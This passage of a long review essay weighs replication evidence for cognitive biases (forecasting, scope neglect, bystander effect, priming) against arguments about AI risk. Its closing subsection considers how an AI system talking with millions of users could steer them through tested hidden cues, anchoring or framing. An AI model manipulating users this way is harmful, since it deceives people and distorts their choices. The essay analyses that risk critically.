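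Studies of professionals avoid the problem of trick questions. In one, doctors estimated the chance of pneumonia in 1,531 patients with a cough. Among patients they gave an 88% chance on average, fewer than 20% had it. In another, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that should have had a 50% chance of including the true height, but none of the ranges included it. The second study is very small, and both are decades old. The verdict on overconfidence as a general trait is "contested", because the error is large in some tasks and nearly absent in others.

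The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Fewer than half finished even by the date they had predicted for the case where everything went "as poorly as it possibly could". Their predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer tended to take longer (r = 0.77).

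*Backward planning* reports that later researchers have found the same tendency in many personal, academic and work tasks. *From Origami to Software Development*, a wider review, reports that underestimates were more common than overestimates, although this depended on the type of study. The original experiment does not seem to have had a large preregistered replication, so its strict verdict is "not tested", even though there is much more support for the general pattern.

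Possible remedies look less well supported. Buehler and colleagues eliminated the bias by having people connect their past experience to the current task. Another study reported that students became more realistic after listing reasons they might do badly in an exam, but Munnich, Ortega and colleagues could not replicate that result in *Reducing the Overconfidence Effect and Planning Fallacy* (2018).

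People in the 1994 experiments underestimated how long their own work would take, but observers tended to overestimate how long someone else would take. If that carries over to AI, developers will expect their systems sooner than they arrive, and outsiders will expect them later. The planning fallacy would then be a reason to discount a company's own launch date, but not an outsider's forecast.

### How well do experts forecast, and how have AI forecasts done?

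The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts in politics and economics over roughly two decades, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts did little better than well-informed non-specialists, and worse than statistical models that projected past trends. Events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big theory did worse than those who drew on many.

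Tetlock and Mellers then led a team in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock's team called the top 2% of forecasters "superforecasters", and most of them continued to do well in later years. Less than an hour of training taught forecasters habits such as starting from how often similar events had happened, and improved accuracy by 6% to 11%. Training also helped in Alpert and Raiffa's work, where explanation and feedback reduced the share of true answers outside people's 98% ranges from 34% to 19%, still far above the 2% it should have been.

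In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Gary Klein, a psychologist who had studied firefighters' intuitions, set out two conditions for trusting an expert's judgement. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and the expert must have had long practice with clear and rapid feedback. Firefighters usually meet both conditions, while long-range political forecasters meet neither. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their judgement is reliable. By this standard, nobody can have expert intuition about when AI will transform society or whether it will cause a catastrophe, because nobody has seen either happen. Predictions about next year's AI test scores come closer to meeting the conditions because the feedback arrives quickly.

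People are only moderately accurate even when they forecast in their own field and get quick feedback. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), researchers bet on whether 28 classic findings would replicate in tests by Feldman's group. Market prices implied that 70% would replicate, and 57% did. In earlier markets of this kind, prices correlated at 0.58 with outcomes, compared with 0.46 for a crude rule based only on the statistical strength of the original result.

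AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, and some famous long-range ones expected AI much too soon. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. Yudkowsky admits he once put a 90% chance on AI being developed between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year, and later called that estimate "complete gibberish". A list of failed predictions will contain too many that expected AI too soon, because predictions of early dates are the first to be proved wrong. A forecast that nothing will happen before 2100, for example, can't yet have failed by being too early.

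Panels of forecasters who made shorter-range predictions in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021, professional forecasters predicted that the best AI system would score about 13% on a test of competition mathematics by the middle of 2022, and the best score was 50%. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute survey, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and AI specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

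A more recent forecast was wrong in the other direction. The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. In early 2026, the project found that measurable progress during 2025 had been about two-thirds as fast as the scenario predicted.

Wording also affects AI forecasts. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, so the wording of the questions probably explains most of the gap of almost 70 years.

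Sceptics are right that AI forecasts deserve little trust when they give precise dates or precise probabilities of catastrophe. But the same evidence counts against confident predictions that advanced AI is many decades away or that the risk is negligible, because those are forecasts too. Low trust in forecasters is a reason to take a wider range of dates and outcomes seriously, and a wider range usually includes more early dates as well as more late ones. Moving the whole range later requires a reason to think that current forecasts are too early. The general record of overconfidence isn't such a reason, and the panels of 2021 and 2022 erred mostly by expecting slower progress.

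## Do people underreact to very large risks?

A person can accept that there is a 5% chance of a catastrophe and still do nothing about it. Writers on AI risk explain this mainly by how people feel and behave once they know of a danger. Some of their explanations are about the public, and others are about developers who might deploy an unsafe system.

### How people judge human extinction

Yudkowsky had no experiments on extinction itself to draw on in his 2008 chapter, but psychologists have since run some. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked people how likely humanity was to die out within about a century. The median answer was 5% in the United States and 15% in China, and an earlier survey of 80 specialists had a median of 6%. These participants did not overlook extinction, although the availability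 explanation suggests that people would because it has never happened. Such answers depend heavily on wording, though. In an older study that asked people for a time frame, only 3.1% gave one of 100 years or less.

How highly Americans prioritized preventing extinction also depended on how they were asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 62.7% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. When another American sample ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said the chance of extinction would have to be 30% for the issue to deserve first place.

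Coleman and colleagues then tried to change these priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Doing so lowered the median probability at which they would put extinction first, from 20% to 9.5%, but hardly affected how they ranked extinction against other issues. In a second experiment, a short lesson on multiplying probabilities by stakes didn't change priorities either. People's priorities may therefore depend little on the probabilities and stakes they state, although both interventions were brief.

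Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether people consider extinction uniquely bad. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who devised the original version, thought the difference between the second and third outcomes was greater than the difference between the first and second, because extinction also removes all future generations. He expected most people to disagree, and most participants did. The table shows the share who judged the difference between the second and third outcomes to be greater, among participants who ranked no catastrophe as best and extinction as worst.

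| Scenario | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of humans | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants live in a utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

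With a world population of eight billion, the first step adds 6.4 billion deaths and the second adds another 1.6 billion. Someone who counts only those deaths is right to find the first step worse. The majority's answer is therefore a mistake only if the loss of future generations matters a great deal, and philosophers disagree about whether it does. The reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who chose the second step, which suggests that many people had not thought about future generations, but it may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

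The main result held up in a preregistered replication with 855 Americans, although the effect of the sterility version was no longer significant. The same team ran all of these studies, and no other group seems to have repeated them. Most arguments about AI risk don't depend on the result, because a system that killed 80% of humanity would be worth preventing on either view. In another of the team's surveys, participants strongly agreed that extinction needs to be prevented (an average of 6 out of 7).

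### Numbers of victims and named victims

Scope neglect might explain why people don't give very large risks higher priority. In the best-known demonstration, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. People told that the nets would save 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, those told 20,000 offered $78, and those told 200,000 offered $88, which is 10% more than the first group offered for a hundredth as many birds.

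Yudkowsky also cites research on human lives, including a study in which a 600-fold increase in the risk of death from drinking water raised what people would pay to avoid it only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. The most widely accepted explanation is that people respond to an image of a single victim, such as an exhausted bird covered in oil, which stays the same however many victims there are.

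Economists have argued for decades about whether such results are typical. The bird study used contingent valuation, which asks people what they would pay for something that has no market price. These surveys can help set damages after an oil spill, so oil companies stood to gain if the answers looked meaningless. The study appeared in a collection of research that Exxon sponsored. The survey's wording may also have affected the answers, because it told people that even 200,000 birds were only about 2% of the population.

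Carson, in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* (1997), argued that insensitivity to scope is not typical of contingent valuation. Even so, Critch's draft lists the paper among its evidence that people are insensitive to scope. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2012), in *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*, objected that the standard test shows only whether people would pay significantly more for a larger benefit, and that a statistically significant increase can still be much too small. They could judge the size of the increase in only three of the studies they examined. Chapman, Bishop and colleagues (2016), in *On the adequacy of scope test results*, replied that the criticism of their study rested on a misinterpretation. Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, surveyed people about oil spills of four sizes in Arctic Norway,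 and their basic analysis was ambiguous about whether the responses were sensitive to scope.

Experiments on charity support scope neglect more clearly. In 2023, Maximilian Maier, Lucius Caviola, Stefan Schubert and Adam Harris reported four studies with 2,045 people and found no evidence that stated donations rose with the size of the group in need. The claim that numbers make no difference is rated "contested". The weaker claim that concern grows much more slowly than the number of victims has more support, and Yudkowsky's argument requires only this weaker claim.

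The identifiable victim effect is the related idea that people give more to help one specific person than to help anonymous victims. It would lead people to do less for the unnamed future victims of an AI disaster. In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), participants could donate any of the $5 they had just earned. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14.

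Maier and colleagues found no such difference in a large preregistered replication. According to FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* entry, identifying the victim explained 0.0% of the variation in donations, and the 95% confidence interval had an upper limit of 0.3%, or a d of about 0.11. An earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies had found a correlation of 0.05, or a d of about 0.10. The replication therefore rules out the large effect in the original study, but its upper limit is just high enough to allow the tiny effect in the meta-analysis.

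The replication used hypothetical donations, whereas the original used real money, so a large test with real money would still be useful. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the earlier studies, correcting for publication bias. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this correction can shrink real effects towards zero, but that objection does not affect the replication itself.

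Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a different classic experiment with 2,003 people. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* entry, they also found no difference in willingness to contribute between a single identified victim and a single unidentified one. The verdict is "failed", at least for stated donations. This failure does not show that people respond properly to large numbers. Maier and colleagues suggested that scope neglect better described their own result, because people offered about as much for one child as for a very large group.

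### Good feelings about a technology

In the standard experiment on the affect heuristic, Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Information that raised the perceived benefits also lowered the perceived risks, although it had no logical bearing on them. The link was stronger under time pressure. Yudkowsky reports that he at first reasoned this way about AI, which seemed to promise the largest benefits of any technology and caused him no anxiety.

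The effect appears to have held up. Emir Efendić, working with Gilad Feldman's group, published a preregistered replication in 2022 that again found perceived risks and benefits moving in opposite directions. Expertise may weaken the effect. When financial analysts in one study judged unfamiliar stocks, they expected the good ones to have both high returns and low risk. For familiar stocks, they expected higher returns to come with higher risk, as economic theory predicts. AI developers know their current systems well, but nobody is familiar with systems far more capable than people. The heuristic could also lead someone who dreads AI to underrate its benefits.

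### Bystanders who see one another and bystanders who don't

Latané and Darley's experiments tested two different reasons for inaction. In one, participants sat in separate rooms and heard another student apparently having an epileptic seizure. Of those who believed nobody else was listening, 85% went for help. When participants believed that four other people could hear it too, only 31% did. If five such people had really been listening, and each had decided independently, the chance that at least one would have helped is

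1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

The victim would have been about as likely to get help from five listeners as from one, even though each of the five was less likely to act. Groups did much worse in the smoke-filled room, where people could see one another staying calm and only 38% of groups of three reported the smoke. Three people deciding independently, each as likely to report it as someone waiting alone, would have done so about 98% of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation for inaction on existential risk depends on this mutual reassurance, and merely expecting someone else to act would not be enough to produce that inaction.

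In a 2011 meta-analysis of studies covering more than 7,700 people, Peter Fischer and colleagues found that the presence of others reduced individual helping by about a third of a standard deviation. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* summarises the meta-analysis as finding a weaker effect when the situation seemed dangerous, when an attacker was present, and when helping risked physical harm. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* goes further, describing the effect as absent in dangerous emergencies and sometimes reversed. Fischer and colleagues also found a smaller effect among people who knew one another, which matters for a company whose engineers work together every day. The classic experiments do not seem to have had a large preregistered replication, so strictly the effect counts as "not tested", despite decades of similar studies.

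Evidence from real emergencies is more hopeful for victims. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander raised by about 10% the odds that somebody would help.

These results are compatible with the bystander effect. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened. Philpot and colleagues note that they did not compare people in groups with people on their own. They also counted gestures as small as a calming one as intervention, and the cameras covered city centres with many bars, where some of the bystanders had probably been drinking.

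Neither the experiments nor the footage closely resembles inaction on AI. A street fight is visible and lasts a few minutes, and one person can often stop it. With AI, people disagree about whether there is an emergency, the danger may develop over years, and it is often unclear what an individual could do. Participants in the survey by Coleman and colleagues rated governments most able to reduce extinction risk (5.8 out of 7) and ordinary citizens least able (3.0). That belief would explain a citizen's inaction even without a bystander effect.

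Mutual reassurance also requires people to hide their concern from one another. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 US survey in which 72.4% agreed that AI safety is one of the most important issues in the world, and 47.9% agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction. Forecasters who predicted the survey's results did not underestimate how threatened the public felt, so this concern was not well hidden. The expectation that someone else will act fits governments and competing companies better. But economic incentives can explain their inaction without any bias, because whoever slows down bears the full loss and shares the safety benefit with everyone else.

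### The other biases in Critch's draft

Besides scope neglect, Critch listed four biases that might lead developers to misjudge their own systems. Research on one of them, the illusion of control, dates from experiments Ellen Langer reported in 1975. Office workers who had chosen their own lottery tickets wanted about $8.67 to sell them, while those who were handed one wanted about $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. As evidence for the effect, Critch cites a 1996 meta-analysis of 53 experiments, which predates modern corrections for publication bias.

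Later work casts doubt on Langer's version of the illusion of control, which is the best known. In 2021, Joowon Klusowski, Deborah Small and Joseph Simmons reported 17 experiments with 10,825 people, and found that choosing rarely made people feel more likely to get a good outcome unless it improved their chances. The verdict is "contested" because these results weaken Langer's version, but other forms of the illusion, such as believing that one's button presses control a light, rest on separate evidence. AI developers do have some control over their systems, and whether they overestimate it is a technical question that experiments with lottery tickets can't settle.

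Escalation of commitment has a better replication record. The first Many Labs project tested a simple form of it, the sunk cost effect, in which people let money already spent influence a decision when it shouldn't. Participants imagined having a ticket to a football match on a freezing day, and were more inclined to go if the ticket was paid for than if it was free. The effect was about 0.3 standard deviations, at least as large as in the original study, so the verdict is "held up".

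Critch also cites experiments about troubled software projects, which are closer to AI development than football tickets are. But a company that continues after spending billions is not necessarily committing the sunk cost fallacy. The money may have bought computers and knowledge that make the next system cheaper to build, and competition may give the company another reason to continue.

Critch relies on a 1989 meta-analysis of 208 experiments for the mere exposure effect, which is people's tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Many of the experiments used simple items such as unfamiliar symbols or photographs of strangers. A 2017 reanalysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking rises with repeated exposure but eventually falls. The basic effect is well supported, but mainly by meta-analyses, so the strict verdict is "not tested". Critch's argument also requires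 that liking a system makes it seem safer, as the affect heuristic would predict. But developers who spend months with a system will also see it fail, which could make it seem less safe.

Optimism bias has attracted the most serious statistical criticism. In the usual test, people say whether they are more or less likely than their peers to suffer something bad, such as a car accident, and most say less likely. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn showed in 2011 that completely unbiased people could give the same answers. Suppose that five people in a hundred will have an accident, and that everyone somehow knows who they are. The average risk is 5%, and 95 people correctly say that theirs is lower. On a scale from −3 (much less likely than average) to 3 (much more likely), the group's average answer would be

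(95 × −3 + 5 × 3) / 100 = −2.7.

A researcher would see strong optimism even though nobody was wrong. Other studies have tested whether people learn more readily from good news about their risks than from bad news, but Hahn, Harris and colleagues have argued that this method can also produce apparent optimism by itself. Tali Sharot, whose work Critch cites, has defended the finding with further analyses, and the verdict is "contested". The two meta-analyses in Critch's draft don't settle the matter, because one is about how optimism relates to a sense of control and the other is about whether people who feel at risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

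The standard test doesn't fit an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, because nobody could have a lower risk than their peers. It fits better if each company believes its own system is safer than its rivals'. But if one or two companies are much more reckless than the rest, most companies could be right.

### What is known about AI developers

No study appears to have tested any of these biases on people who build advanced AI. In studies of other people, the best-supported explanations are that concern grows too slowly with the number of victims, that liking a technology makes it seem safer, and that past spending makes people reluctant to abandon a project. All three could plausibly affect AI developers, but experiments on donors and students do not show how strongly.

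Surveys of AI researchers at least show that they do not dismiss the danger. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median of the 1,321 answers as 5% and the mean as 16.2%. Another group in the survey answered a question only about extinction or disempowerment caused by a failure to control AI, and its median was higher, at 10%. Those medians break the conjunction rule, since a narrower outcome cannot be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Even specialists' estimates of the risk therefore seem to depend on wording.

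Differences in knowledge may explain some of the disagreement between researchers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about them were the least worried. They might become more concerned if they read more, or they might have read little because they already thought the arguments were weak. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could test them by giving a random half of a group of developers the main arguments, including the best objections, and comparing how both halves judge the same worrying test results.

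## Can behaviour be steered by cues people do not notice?

Anchoring and scope neglect involve information that people know they are considering. Research on priming led to the stronger claim that a passing word or picture can change what people do without their knowing it. If that were true, irrelevant words and pictures could easily distort people's beliefs, and an AI system that talks to millions of people might steer them with cues too slight to notice. Psychologists have used "priming" for at least three effects, with very different replication records.

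### Three effects with one name

People recognise "cat" slightly faster after "dog" than after "bus", an effect called semantic priming. In the usual test, participants see a string of letters and press one key if it is a word and another if it isn't. For *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues tested 25,163 people in 19 languages. Each saw about 800 strings, half of them invented. The finding held up: a related word sped up recognition by about 31 milliseconds on average, and the effect appeared in all 19 languages. An earlier project in English had found 23 to 25 milliseconds. However, the test can't identify people who are especially easy to prime, because results from two halves of each person's trials hardly agreed (a reliability of 0.08).

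In incidental priming of behaviour, a cue is supposed to change what people do. In the classic experiments, from 1996, John Bargh, Mark Chen and Lara Burrows asked students to make sentences out of scrambled words. For some students, the words included several related to old age. An assistant secretly timed the students as they left along a corridor, and those who had seen the old-age words took about a second longer to walk 9.75 metres. In another experiment, the words were about rudeness or politeness, and participants then had to wait while the experimenter talked to someone else. *A replication failure*, a set of course notes, quotes the average time before participants interrupted as 326 seconds after rude words, 519 after neutral words and 558 after polite words. The proposed explanation was that a word activates a stereotype or trait, which activates the matching behaviour.

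Goal priming is supposed to make people want something. In a typical experiment, researchers hide words such as "win" and "succeed" in a puzzle and measure how hard people try at the next task. Amanda Shantz and Gary Latham showed staff at a fundraising call centre a photograph of a woman winning a race, and reported that the staff raised nearly 30% more money. If such cues work by making people want a goal, they should lose their effect when people have a reason not to value it.

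### Slow walkers, flags and banknotes

Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the walking experiment in Brussels with 120 students, twice as many as in the two original versions combined. They replaced the stopwatch with infrared sensors and kept the experimenters from knowing which words each student had seen. Students who had seen the old-age words took 6.27 seconds and the others took 6.39, so the words did not slow them down. The words did not go entirely unnoticed, since students who had seen them chose the elderly person more often than chance would predict when they later had to pick one of four pictures.

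Doyen and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 50 more students, leading half of the ten experimenters to expect that the old-age words would slow people down and the other half to expect the opposite. When experimenters expected slowness, the sensors recorded 6.95 seconds for students who had seen the old-age words and 6.52 for the rest. With the other experimenters, the sensors recorded almost no difference, but the experimenters' own stopwatch timings had the primed students walking faster. Expectations could therefore have produced the 1996 result by changing how experimenters behaved or how they timed people. Doyen and colleagues still thought the words might contribute when other cues supported them. Their second experiment was as small as the ones they were questioning, so its positive result needs replication too.

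Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) describes an earlier sign that the effect might not replicate: a 1998 article by Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues in which two comparisons gave effect sizes of d = 0.25 and d = 0.29, neither statistically significant. They treated the result as a discovery about the conditions under which the effect occurs rather than reporting a failed replication.

The first Many Labs project, which found very large anchoring effects, also tested two kinds of incidental priming. In one experiment, participants looked at photographs, some of which contained American flags, and then answered questions about politics. In the other, participants read instructions with a faint image of banknotes behind them and then said how fair they found the existing social system. The original studies reported that flags made people more conservative (d = 0.50) and that money made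 them more supportive of the system (d = 0.80). With thousands of participants in each test, Many Labs found effects of 0.03 and −0.02.

A later project tested whether primes affect how people judge others. In 1979, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer found that people who unscrambled many hostile sentences went on to judge a man as more hostile. *Registered Replication Report* (McCarthy and colleagues, 2018) repeated this in many laboratories, and the hostile sentences raised ratings of the man's hostility by only 0.08 scale points. On a second measure, the effect was the same size but in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

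Kahneman had praised this research in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), where he told readers that "disbelief is not an option". In 2012 he sent an open letter to Bargh and other priming researchers, which *Kahneman's Open Letter to Priming Researchers* discusses as part of the wider replication crisis. He warned them that their field had become the "poster child for doubts about the integrity of psychological research", and proposed that laboratories check one another's results. In 2017 he conceded that he had "placed too much faith in underpowered studies". He still believed that cues could prime actions, but he no longer thought the effects were as large or as reliable as he had suggested in the book.

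### Pooled results and the appeal to context

The most recent synthesis, *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024), covers 70 close replications of 49 findings. Of the 18 replications that involved an author of the original study, 12 succeeded, with an average d of 0.40. None of the 52 by independent teams succeeded, and their average d was 0.002. The original researchers may have known how to make the experiments work, or they may have repeated the practices that inflated their first results. Only one of the 27 preregistered replications succeeded, compared with 11 of the other 43. That difference favours the second explanation, although independent teams may also have been more likely to preregister.

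Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier in *Priming Behavior*. They pooled 351 studies, most of them original experiments, and called the effect real and robust. The table shows their result and those of the earlier meta-analyses they list.

| Meta-analysis | Average d | After correction, or in preregistered studies |
|---|---|---|
| Cues of many kinds (2023) | 0.37 | 0.27 or 0.03, depending on the assumed bias; 0.02 if preregistered |
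| Achievement (2021) | 0.44 | Publication bias not assessed |
| Money (2019) | 0.31 | 0.01 if preregistered |
| Words for actions and goals (2016) | 0.35 | Still positive, using older corrections |
| Religion (2016) | 0.40 | Still positive, using older corrections |

The two corrected figures for 2023 come from different assumptions about publication. The estimate is 0.27 if journals strongly favour significant results in either direction, and 0.03 if they favour only those in the predicted direction. The second assumption seems closer to reality, because priming researchers usually had a prediction to confirm. Dai and colleagues relied on the first assumption, and on another method that still gave 0.14 when they assumed journals almost never published unsupportive results. All of these estimates depend on a level of bias that was assumed rather than measured, so the true size of the effect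 remains uncertain.

The preregistered studies avoid that problem, but they supplied only 13 of the 856 effects, and their average effect could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.20 to 0.24. Dai and colleagues add that most of these studies were replications. They argue that replicators can also make choices that favour a null result, and that journals may now prefer failed replications.

Replication Index's *Priming* (2026) objects that an average over many kinds of cue doesn't identify any one procedure that reliably works. It adds that 84% of the effects came from cues that people could plainly see, and only 38% came from studies that questioned participants carefully about what they had noticed. The meta-analysis therefore contains little evidence about whether unnoticed cues influence behaviour, even if its average is correct.

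The most common defence of priming is that it depends on context. Joseph Cesario, Wolfgang Stroebe and Fritz Strack argue that a cue that works in one culture or decade may fail in another, so a failed replication may only reveal an unspecified condition. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that all 52 independent attempts would have had to encounter such a condition. The results of those attempts also varied no more than expected by chance, but they should have varied more if the effect were present in some settings and absent in others. Another defence is that replicators lack the original researchers' skill, but more than 160 people worked on the independent replications.

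Goal priming has slightly better support. Dai and colleagues found that cues naming an action or goal had an effect of about 0.38 under normal conditions, which reversed to −0.45 when experimenters made the goal less attractive. Other cues, such as money or religion, showed no such change. This fits the idea that goals are involved, but making a goal more attractive did not strengthen the effect, and about nine in ten of the effects came from studies that never varied how attractive the goal was. In 2013, Christine Harris and colleagues reported two failed replications of a well-known goal-priming experiment. The verdict is "contested" for goal priming and "failed" for old-age words, flags and banknotes.

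### Contamination, and believing before doubting

The failed experiments were popular among writers on rationality. The list of posts under LessWrong's *Replication Crisis* shows that news of failed replications of the walking study had reached the site by March 2012. Yudkowsky's main argument about contamination, in *Priming and Contamination* (2007), relied on semantic priming and anchoring rather than on that study. Anchoring has held up. One of his examples comes from Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack, who asked people whether the average temperature in Germany was above or below a given figure, either 5°C or 20°C. People given 5°C were then quicker to recognise words such as "cold" and "snow", and those given 20°C were quicker with "hot" and "sun".

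Yudkowsky concluded that an idea calls up other thoughts that agree with it, which protect it from doubt, and that "one quick flash" can be enough to settle what someone will believe. There is excellent evidence that cues call up related thoughts. The evidence that those thoughts then settle beliefs comes mainly from cases where people are estimating numbers. The hostility experiment directly tested whether such thoughts affect judgements about a person, and found almost no effect.

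Another problem, raised by a reader of the post, is that an idea should call up everything related to it, including objections. Someone replied in the comments that the brain primes compatible information much more strongly, citing the question about German temperatures. But some of the strongest pairs in Buchanan and colleagues' data were "golden" and "silver", and "blind" and "deaf". The words in each pair are closely associated, but neither supports the other, so semantic priming alone is no reason to expect an idea to call up thoughts that agree with it.

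The post's practical example is also weak. It cites a 1998 study by Brian Wansink and colleagues as evidence that signs such as "Limit 12 per customer" make shoppers buy more. Cornell University found in 2018 that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, including misreporting data. That is a good reason to want an independent replication, though it does not show that the 1998 study is wrong.

Yudkowsky's *Do We Believe Everything We're Told?* (2007) uses Daniel Gilbert's proposal that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and can reject it only afterwards, with effort. Gilbert traced this view to Spinoza and contrasted it with Descartes's view that people first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. If Spinoza was right, distraction should make people remember false statements as true, but not true statements as false.

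In 1990, Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone showed people unfamiliar statements, each then labelled true or false, and sometimes interrupted them. Interruptions hardly affected memory for true statements (58% correct, compared with 55% without them), but reduced accuracy for false ones from 55% to 35%. In 1993, Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone had people read crime reports in which text colour marked some details as false, and then recommend a prison sentence.

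| Average sentence recommended | False details made the crime seem worse | False details made it seem less serious |
|---|---|---|
| Readers also searching for the digit 5 | 11.15 years | 5.83 years |
| Readers without the extra task | 7.03 years | 6.03 years |

Later studies challenged Gilbert's explanation. In 2005, Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov found that interruption did not have this effect when people could learn something useful from a statement being false. Tobias Richter and colleagues reported in 2009 that people could quickly reject false statements if they had relevant knowledge. In 2018, Myrto Pantazi, Mikhail Kissine and Olivier Klein used crime reports similar to Gilbert's and found that false details influenced readers whether or not they were distracted. That result supports a general tendency to believe what one reads, but not the idea that distraction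 stops people from rejecting it. The verdict on automatic belief is "contested".

Yudkowsky's advice not to read unreliable material while doing something else depends on the distraction effect, but the advice in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* does not. That essay also cites Gilbert, though its main example is a false story about paramedics that Yudkowsky found a way to explain despite feeling that it didn't quite fit. Treating that feeling as a sign that the story may be false is sensible however belief works.

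### Could an AI steer people with hidden cues?

If a few words about old age could slow people's walking, a system that chooses every word in a conversation would have great power over its users, who could not resist an influence they had not noticed. Mac Giolla and colleagues similarly argue that priming attracted so much attention because subtle cues with large effects would be an unprecedented tool for influencing behaviour. This version of the argument depended on studies that later failed to replicate for its evidence that the effects were large.

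Tiny effects could still matter in a system with many users. The independent replications are compatible with an average d of up to about 0.03. If half of one million users would choose an option without any cue, an effect of that size would raise the share to about 51.2%, or 12,000 more people. That would hardly change the odds for any one person, but it could decide a close election. An experimenter would need about 17,400 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is far more than most psychology laboratories can recruit but easy for a company with a popular chatbot.

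A company or an AI system could also test thousands of cues that no psychologist has tried, and some might work better than flags and banknotes. It would have to retest the apparent winners on new users, because the best of a thousand useless cues will look effective by chance. The replication record therefore doesn't rule out hidden steering, but anyone who predicts it now needs new evidence.

A different argument for concern is that people may see a cue but overlook its influence. Doyen and colleagues point out that participants in a priming study may be unaware of the cue, of their own response, or of the connection between the two. Only the last is necessary for manipulation. An assistant that mentions a high price first, or describes an option by its losses instead of its gains, is using anchoring or framing, and both effects replicated well in large multi-lab projects. Matrice Jacobine's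 linkpost *Priming effects are fake, but framing effects are real* (2025) notes that people once took priming and framing as evidence that almost unnoticeable factors easily sway judgement. The failure of priming weakens that general claim but not the evidence for framing. AI systems may also persuade people through open argument, without any hidden cue.

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems from using "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. On present evidence, manipulative or deceptive techniques are the more likely danger, and a regulator who looked only for hidden words and images would miss them.

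## Does wanting a conclusion distort how people reason about AI?

AI developers earn more if their systems seem safe enough to sell, and people who have warned of disaster for years would lose some standing if the danger turned out to be small. Each camp can therefore accuse the other of believing what suits it. Supporting this accusation requires evidence that people's wishes change how they reason, but many of the classic experiments show only that people with different beliefs judge the same evidence differently. That could happen even if they had no preference about which answer was true.

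### How different beliefs can imitate different wishes

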